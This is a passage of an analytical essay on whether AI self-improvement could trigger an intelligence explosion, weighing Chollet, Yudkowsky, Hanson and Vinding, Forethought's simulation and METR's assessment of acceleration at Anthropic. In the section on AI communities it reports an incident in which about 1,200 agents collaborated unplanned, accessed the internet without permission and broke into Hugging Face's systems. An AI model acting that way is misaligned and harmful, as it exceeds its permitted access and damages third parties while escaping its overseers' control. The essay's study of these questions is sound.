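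Progress in mathematics also accumulates unusually well. Anyone can reuse a result that someone has added to Lean's library, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean therefore gets easier and faster to use as more people contribute. By contrast, companies may learn very little from another company's successful reorganisation.

Claude had human help with some of this. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which experts were still checking in late November. If it is correct, a human could prove the hypothesis without AI. But no group of people has solved so many well-known problems in six months, so the speed and quantity are superhuman regardless of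 how much credit Claude deserves for any single proof.

### What the proof suggests about other fields

Before the hypothesis was proved, many people thought only a frighteningly capable machine could find a proof. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that such an AI "is not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky called proving the hypothesis the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium.

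An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis could mean that general superintelligence is close, or that the proof never required it. Williams takes the second possibility seriously, and imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Chess is a precedent. People once regarded it as a test of general intelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little else.

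Claude's models can do far more than a chess computer, but the proof suggests their abilities are uneven. Alpöge's attempt to produce a version that people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. AI did superbly at producing a valid proof, which a computer can check, but badly at making it illuminating to mathematicians, which a computer can't check. This is only one attempt at an unusually long proof, but it is what we would expect if skill depends on feedback.

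The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. It argues that excellence at one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere, and that an obvious mistake doesn't prove a lack of outstanding general intelligence. By the second argument, sceptics can't rule out such intelligence in a model that proves theorems just because it fails to plan a wedding.

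The year's results do weaken confident predictions that AI won't master other fields for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. People who know a field well can evidently misjudge how soon AI will master it.

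### How skill could spread to slower fields

The best argument for premise 5 is that an excellent AI researcher could work on the problem of slow feedback itself. People become good managers after a few hundred important decisions, so it must be possible to learn management without millions of trials. Forethought roughly estimates that a person takes in a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than a large language model is trained on. AI researchers could look for learning methods that need no more practice than people do.

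They could test such methods quickly. A company might give a model twenty examples of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, measure how well it does on the next hundred, and select the methods that learn fastest. The puzzles would have checkable answers, but the skill of learning from few examples might carry over to fields without them. It would still take a year or more to find out whether the skill had carried over to management.

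AI could also gather experience in parallel. A model that advised 100,000 companies could learn from 100,000 company-years of results every year, far more than any human manager sees in a lifetime. That would help a great deal with noisy feedback but would not shorten the delay, since the consequences of a five-year plan would still take five years to appear.

In some fields, it may also be impossible to do much better than the best humans. If a new company's success depends mostly on luck, even a perfect investor would often be wrong. Nobody knows how much of politics or business is like this. I expect superhuman AI researchers would make AI much better at nearly everything, but for years its lead over people could be enormous in mathematics and modest in politics.

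### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

A deeper objection is that premise 5 misunderstands what intelligence is. François Chollet, creator of the widely used machine-learning library Keras, raised this objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than random chance on average across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus.

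Yudkowsky replied that most "possible problems" have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He used a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives a 50% chance of heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. If a coin has a 73% chance of heads, always predicting 73% works best. But after a few hundred tosses the rule does nearly as well on that coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss.

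This answers Chollet's theorem, since one method can clearly be more general than another in an orderly world. But it doesn't show that training on code and mathematics produces the more general method.

Chollet also argued that if brains determined what people could achieve, those with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky again has the better argument. He answered that human brains are all much alike, so we can infer little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. The fact that the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

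Chollet's strongest point is that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. In his view, no individual could build an AI system more intelligent than a human, though civilisation might over a long time. He saw no reason why a single AI should be able to do what a single person can't.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw no clear reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

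But the reason for this also makes premise 5 doubtful. A program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, instantly and without error, whereas in science the only way to check an idea is by experiment. Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience of the world doesn't mean needing a lot of it, but it doesn't follow that a little is enough. The Go example would be better evidence if it came from a field where results take years to check.

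Chollet accepts that AI can speed up research. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that self-improvement is real but doesn't usually explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times as fast.

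### Hanson's case against one project racing ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records the economist Robin Hanson's debates with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and on stage in 2011. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" leap, in which one AI system would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that gives fifteen reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Hanson compares the idea to a comic-book plot with a lone genius and a secret laboratory. His central argument is that a brain, like a city, works well because of a mass of useful detail, so one brilliant change to the overall design won't improve everything. He also thinks humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture,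 which may have required only a small difference in brains. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the evidence Hanson cites is often weaker than his wording suggests.

If Hanson is right that intelligence depends mostly on many details, an AI that is excellent at AI research would still have to improve thousands of separate skills, many of them with slow feedback. Language models are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because a single design trained on a lot of text acquired some skill at law, poetry and programming all at once. The gains from the transformer suggest that design also mattered more than Hanson expected. He also did badly on timing, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that AI was probably at least a century away.

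However, people wrote the text, and it contained the accumulated detail Hanson had in mind. One commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* agreed with Hanson about the importance of human-made content, but sided with Yudkowsky on another point because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. More recent gains have come from training on particular kinds of task, which fits Hanson's view better than the first years of language models did.

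Hanson's doubt that an intelligence explosion would be "local", with one project pulling far ahead of the rest, has also held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic solved famous problems within weeks of each other, and neither has left the other far behind. But premise 5 doesn't require a single winner, since several companies could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Hanson has also argued that the world economy could start growing much faster. He mostly disputes the idea that one machine could take over the world in a few weeks.

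In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania 2023), Hanson adds that companies are already a kind of superintelligence, and that they improve only slowly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that large organisations are only somewhat superintelligent, and that AI will go much further. The reply is fair, but it assumes that AI will go much further, which is the point in dispute.

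### More than thinking

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks people use "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. One is cognitive ability, such as reasoning. The other is the ability to achieve goals of any kind, which also depends on factories, energy and tools. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already run at 15–40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers can double their efficiency only once or twice more.

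In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that better tools have always helped to build the next tools, as Intel's chips have, without causing runaway growth. He adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

Vinding's argument goes too far as an objection to premise 5. An AI system could outthink every scientist and strategist alive, and so count as superintelligent, before the economy had the new power stations it needed. The argument is much stronger against the idea that superintelligence would immediately transform everything else. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

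The two senses overlap in fields where thinking depends on experiments. To become far better than today's biologists at predicting how an untested drug affects people, anyone would need either new data or a much better use of old data. It is unclear how much more could be learned from the old data, and the results in mathematics can't settle this because mathematicians need no data.

### What the "self" in self-improvement is

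Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. People or programs choose a model's tasks, judge its answers and decide what to change. Every automatic loop therefore needs a signal to replace human judgement, and Salvaggio thinks good signals exist for only part of the work. He compares a closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which amplifies the same sound until it becomes a howl.

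He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but otherwise did very badly. They kept going when an approach had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. This adds to the doubts about research judgement. It matters here because a system that can't abandon a bad idea in its own field is unlikely to do so in medicine.

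Defenders can reply to both Chollet and Salvaggio that a superintelligence need not be a single machine. If intelligence belongs to communities, millions of copies of an AI can form one, building on books, software and one another's results. Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters whether we call such a system one agent or a hundred. He also thinks human groups set a low standard, because people pool their thinking so badly that Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online.

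There is some evidence that AI agents can organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an alarming incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Nobody had planned for the agents to collaborate, but they set up a makeshift message board and worked together through it. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

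Disagreeing productively is harder than working together, and it may be difficult for AI copies with the same training, though they could learn different things from different work. The community reply therefore answers most of Chollet's objection. But a community of AIs would still lack the laboratories, patients and customers that are part of human civilisation. A million AI researchers could discuss cancer well, for example, but they would need someone to run the trials.

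### How far the loop could run

If premise 5 is true, the next question is how much AI could improve before software reached its limits. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated this for Forethought in August 2025. Their simulation starts when AI can do all of AI research. Thirty AI researchers replace each human one, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, and no company pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

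Davidson and Houlden drew the following inputs at random, many times over, and looked at how often each outcome occurred.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

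Davidson and Houlden found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from new chips. Since they credit software with half of recent progress, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

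For scale, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They think progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but could not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limit. With all the inputs at their middle values, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. By then, progress is at most about a third faster than at the start. Nearly all of the speed-up in the middle case therefore comes from the initial jump, when the automated researchers arrive, rather than from the feedback loop. The more dramatic outcomes require a high *r* and a distant limit.

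The distance to the limit is the least certain input. Thorstad was right that a limit must exist, but Davidson and Houlden had to guess where it is. They started by assuming that training the first fully automated researcher would take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning. They then listed ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a brain.

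| Improvement over human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best features of different people | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |
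| All of these multiplied together | 7,290 | 90 trillion |

Davidson and Houlden thought the high total counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 billion. The cut is sensible, but it lowers the figure by a factor of 9,000 on judgement alone. Even their low estimate, a millionfold gain overall, is far larger than any gain seen so far. They mention a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years, and don't know of a much larger one over any period.

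The other inputs also depend on judgement. For the initial speed-up, they used a survey of five researchers, some estimates by other forecasters and a simple economic formula. Most of these gave figures between 10 and 28 times, and they chose a central estimate of 8 to be cautious. For *r*, they started with a measured value of 1.4 from image recognition, raised it to 4 to allow for better capabilities and improvements after initial training, and then lowered it in three steps to 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but slightly different guesses would have put the central estimate below 1.

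Davidson and Houlden also fixed the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, although data on companies' past spending leave its value very uncertain. In another version of the simulation, AI takes over research gradually, and they assumed higher returns and a more distant limit. In that version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%.

Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. I would treat the 60% as a sign that a few years' progress in one year is a realistic possibility, not as a probability to plan around. The 60% is also conditional on full automation having already happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is lower.

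The simulation can't test premise 5, because it represents AI's abilities with a single number for skill at AI research. Davidson and Houlden expect the resulting AI to be significantly superhuman in many fields, assuming that abilities will keep rising with training efficiency as they have in the past. But in the past, developers were also adding human text on every subject as they improved their software. Davidson and Houlden admit that further progress may require a lot of computing power to generate good data. AI can generate and check that data itself in mathematics, but in medicine there would still be only one year of clinical trials in a year when AI research advanced by three years.

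## What has been measured inside AI companies

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can do all of AI research. No company has reached that point, but several have automated enough of it that any feedback should be starting to affect how fast their models improve. Until recently, outsiders had only the companies' own statements about this. The best evidence so far is an assessment that METR published in November 2026, based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

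### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

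METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

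The interval holds only if METR analysed the scores the right way. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that the past year brought only about five extra weeks of progress, too little for anyone to have noticed, while 2.9 would mean almost two extra years.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

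METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a little less than the doubling in overall pace.

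Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about why the acceleration happened, which is the most important point. Even the full evidence might not settle that question. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

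The outside access corrected the impression left by Anthropic's public risk report in August, which put the gain from AI below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the private version's leading indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

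Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company must treat AI as dramatically accelerating progress once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The plausible range for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether Anthropic is above or below two.

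### One jump or a faster trend

A single unusually good model could make a year's progress look fast. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. If the pace doubles, the index rises by 20 points in the next year. It also rises by 20 if the old pace continues and one new family of models adds a one-time gain of 10 points. The difference appears only after the second year, when the index has gained 40 points in total if the pace doubled and 30 if it did not.

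The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos, the family of models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after it. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they keep scoring above the old trend. An earlier Anthropic document estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

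The data from the internal models make a single jump less likely, but outsiders know least about these models, and they extend the record by only a few months. A second jump, or a burst of easy improvements that lasted a year and a half, would look much the same. METR's 1.9 is an average over the whole year, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 2.5, as it would if the loop were strengthening, or went to 1.9 and stayed there.

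A higher score also may not mean better research. Indexes of this kind usually put benchmarks on a common scale, where a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Equal steps on that scale may not help a researcher equally. The benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to verify.

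Revenue would be a good check on whether AI progress is accelerating, because it doesn't depend on benchmark scores. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

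In an invented example, one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Faster growth in combined revenue is therefore weak evidence that any one company is accelerating.

### Cotra's route to researchers ten times as fast

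Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, and argues that if overall progress has doubled, the people doing the research must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. The table shows the steps in her argument.

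| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | METR's estimate is right | 2 times |
| Progress in algorithms | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, at first | Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour, today | Faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner | About 10 times |

Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If each had supplied half of the progress and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit are both uncertain.

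Better algorithms depend on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute follows its previous trend, research output rises only with the square root of labour. Multiplying research output by 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms are now 30% more efficient than they would have been at the old pace, and the effort needed to improve them further rises in proportion. Improving them 2.5 times as fast would have taken 6.25 times the labour at the start, and would now take about 10.6 times.

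Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar comparison. Redwood asked whether Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who somehow worked four hours in every hour. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

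Cotra's figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But people are bad at judging their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure from the spring was very likely too high, and they mention an influential 2025 study in which AI tools made engineers less productive.

The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent progress. If they supplied 80% of it, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and about 5 times the labour would be enough at first. The weight on labour matters even more. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the labour needed is about 4 times as much with a labour weight of 70%, and about 21 times as much with a weight of 30%. Any increase in that range would still be remarkable, and would mean that AI helps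 researchers with much more than typing code.

The acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up researchers more, and the next models would then arrive sooner and be better still. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. She expects AI researchers to keep getting faster by default.

Her own point about ideas getting harder to find shows how much this requires. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff, experiment compute and the efficiency of algorithms were all roughly tripling every year. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, their efficiency rises about 16-fold a year. Under the paper's estimate of the returns to research, total research effort would also have to rise about 16-fold a year to hold that pace. If compute still triples and labour counts for half of research effort, labour has to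 grow 81-fold a year. Human staff would triple, so AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by a further 27 every year.

Staff estimates rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in the autumn, or roughly fivefold a year. On these assumptions, that growth is far too slow to maintain the doubled pace, let alone increase it. The assumptions could be wrong, and the staff estimates are too unreliable to prove anyone wrong. But the calculation shows that a tenfold gain in labour need not lead to an explosion, because progress can soon slow down again. Superintelligence within a year is possible only if AI's contribution grows much faster than it seems to have grown so far, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than it used to.

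### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the conclusion that full automation of AI research will come sooner from the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that. Cotra's extrapolation combines the two.

He has moved strongly towards the first. AI already speeds up research more than he expected, and it is improving faster, so full automation is closer and companies are approaching it more quickly. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached a similar view by extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

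Davidson has become only moderately more confident that there will be an intelligence explosion. He divides the loop into three stages, each of which has to be strong enough for an explosion to happen.

1. *Better models supply more research labour.* Labour seems to have grown a lot while scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

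2. *More labour produces more total research effort.* This is where a shortage of chips would matter. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of the shortage. Davidson thinks this stage is only slightly stronger than he believed.

3. *More effort produces better models.* Some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier for reasons other than AI. That makes this stage a bit stronger too.

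The evidence for these stages isn't independent. Nobody measured the growth in labour directly, so inferring it from the pace of progress requires assumptions about the other two stages, as Davidson recognises. A reader who doubts that AI has supplied much extra labour has to explain the faster progress by a stronger third stage or by faster growth in hiring or experiment compute. That is a good argument against dismissing the whole result, but it also means that the data don't yet show which stage changed.

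The formula for substituting labour for compute gives a rough test of the second stage. If AI labour has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast while experiment compute followed its earlier trend, and the formula gives labour and compute equal weights, the elasticity of substitution must be at least 0.57. That rules out values near zero but allows values like 0.7, at which unlimited labour would make research at most five times as productive.

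Davidson thinks a limit of that kind is plausible, with compute capping progress at several times today's pace. He says progress may also depend on algorithms that work only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that either outcome is still possible.

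### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, turns the same three stages into a number. METR published a note on it in July, and the calculation below comes from the September version. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

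Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Improving algorithms by roughly 15% raises a model's score by one point and makes the next improvement about 15% harder to find. If the better model adds 15% to the company's research effort, that exactly offsets the added difficulty. If it adds more, progress speeds up even with no new staff or chips.

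Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close companies were by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no net help in early 2025, and used the Anthropic survey in which researchers reported a fourfold gain a year later. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop was at about 60% of the strength it needed.

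That is much closer than Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. But the 9% is a high estimate, because it treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs compute. If labour has half the weight in research effort, fourfold labour only doubles the effort, which gives 4.4% per point, and the loop has about 30% of the required strength.

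The more recent figures narrow the gap only if the latest models caused the increase. Suppose, as an invented example, that the models behind Cotra's tenfold estimate score 6 points more than Opus 4.8. A rise from a fourfold to a tenfold gain over those 6 points is about 16% per point, just above the threshold. If labour counts for half, the rise is about 8% per point, well below the threshold. The average since early 2025 is under the threshold either way.

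The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of progress in algorithms vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and each implies a different threshold if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (estimate for small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (estimate for the largest models) | 18% |
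| 3 times (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times (highest estimate) | 7% |

If the highest estimate were right, a return of 9% per point would already be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. But the error could just as easily be in the other direction. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding models suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. That would mean companies got less progress from each unit of effort, which raises the threshold.

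In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, since none of the evidence for a bottleneck was overwhelming. In every version of the calculation that uses Anthropic's survey, the loop is no longer negligible. Burtsev's model shows that it could pass the threshold some time before anyone noticed a change in the pace.

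### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October and found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational effort.

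A leading company had automated most of its coding without any visible effect on its overall pace, which supports Narayanan's warning that one kind of automation need not lead to the next. This doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic may have automated more of its research, and the two companies use different indexes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what we would expect if some companies had sped up and others hadn't.

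A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant only that AI now helps with most of the work, which is consistent with the October report. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend. But no outsider has checked Google's index as METR checked Anthropic's, so both his remark and the October report are weaker evidence than METR's assessment.

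OpenAI's September figures mostly measure how much work its agents do, not how much faster its models improve. Agents did more in every phase of research than in January, which could be a sign of rapid automation. Naam reads the figures differently, arguing that AI can still automate only short stretches of the process.

The rate of human intervention supports Naam's reading as a description of August. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Even if an agent could do half of such tasks without help, and a week's work consisted of five in a row, it would complete only about 3% of weeks unaided. But Naam's reading was a poor basis for predicting the following year, because better models would quickly change this result. An agent that could do 90% of the tasks without help would complete 59% of weeks.

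### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI makes research much faster, public discoveries should be arriving faster too. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) collects records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms and looks for a change in their pace around January.

They found the clearest change in software security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of those. In one database, newly reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers had exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after it is reported, but some of the extra discoveries are probably not very important.

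Cunningham and Rush thought that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, for example, roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. The autumn's proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, have since made the acceleration hard to deny.

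The result most relevant to self-improvement concerned optimisation, or making a program faster or more accurate. Cunningham and Rush followed seven optimisation efforts and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. AI had made five contributions to the public contest to train NanoGPT faster, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

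One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has changed sharply since then. It describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, about fifty times the drop from those six combined, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). This example shows that a flat trend can end quickly, although the exponent concerns ever larger matrices and lowering it doesn't by itself make training cheaper.

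Cunningham and Rush were puzzled that optimisation lagged behind, because AI had done well on individual optimisation problems. They suggest that people may have spent much more money on finding security flaws, or that AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others. AI companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, which would reconcile the flat public record with METR's findings at Anthropic. This explanation suits people who believe in the loop, because secret discoveries can't be counted, but companies do have strong commercial reasons to hide them.

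### Which doubts the measurements weaken

METR's assessment counts most against the claim that automated coding makes no real difference to AI progress. If coding took up 40% of a research project and AI helped only with the coding, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.67 times. If algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast, then AI also helps with other parts of research, or researchers now work differently because code takes so little effort to produce. Naam's observation in September that progress wasn't accelerating no longer holds for Anthropic, unless the least favourable analyses of the scores are right.

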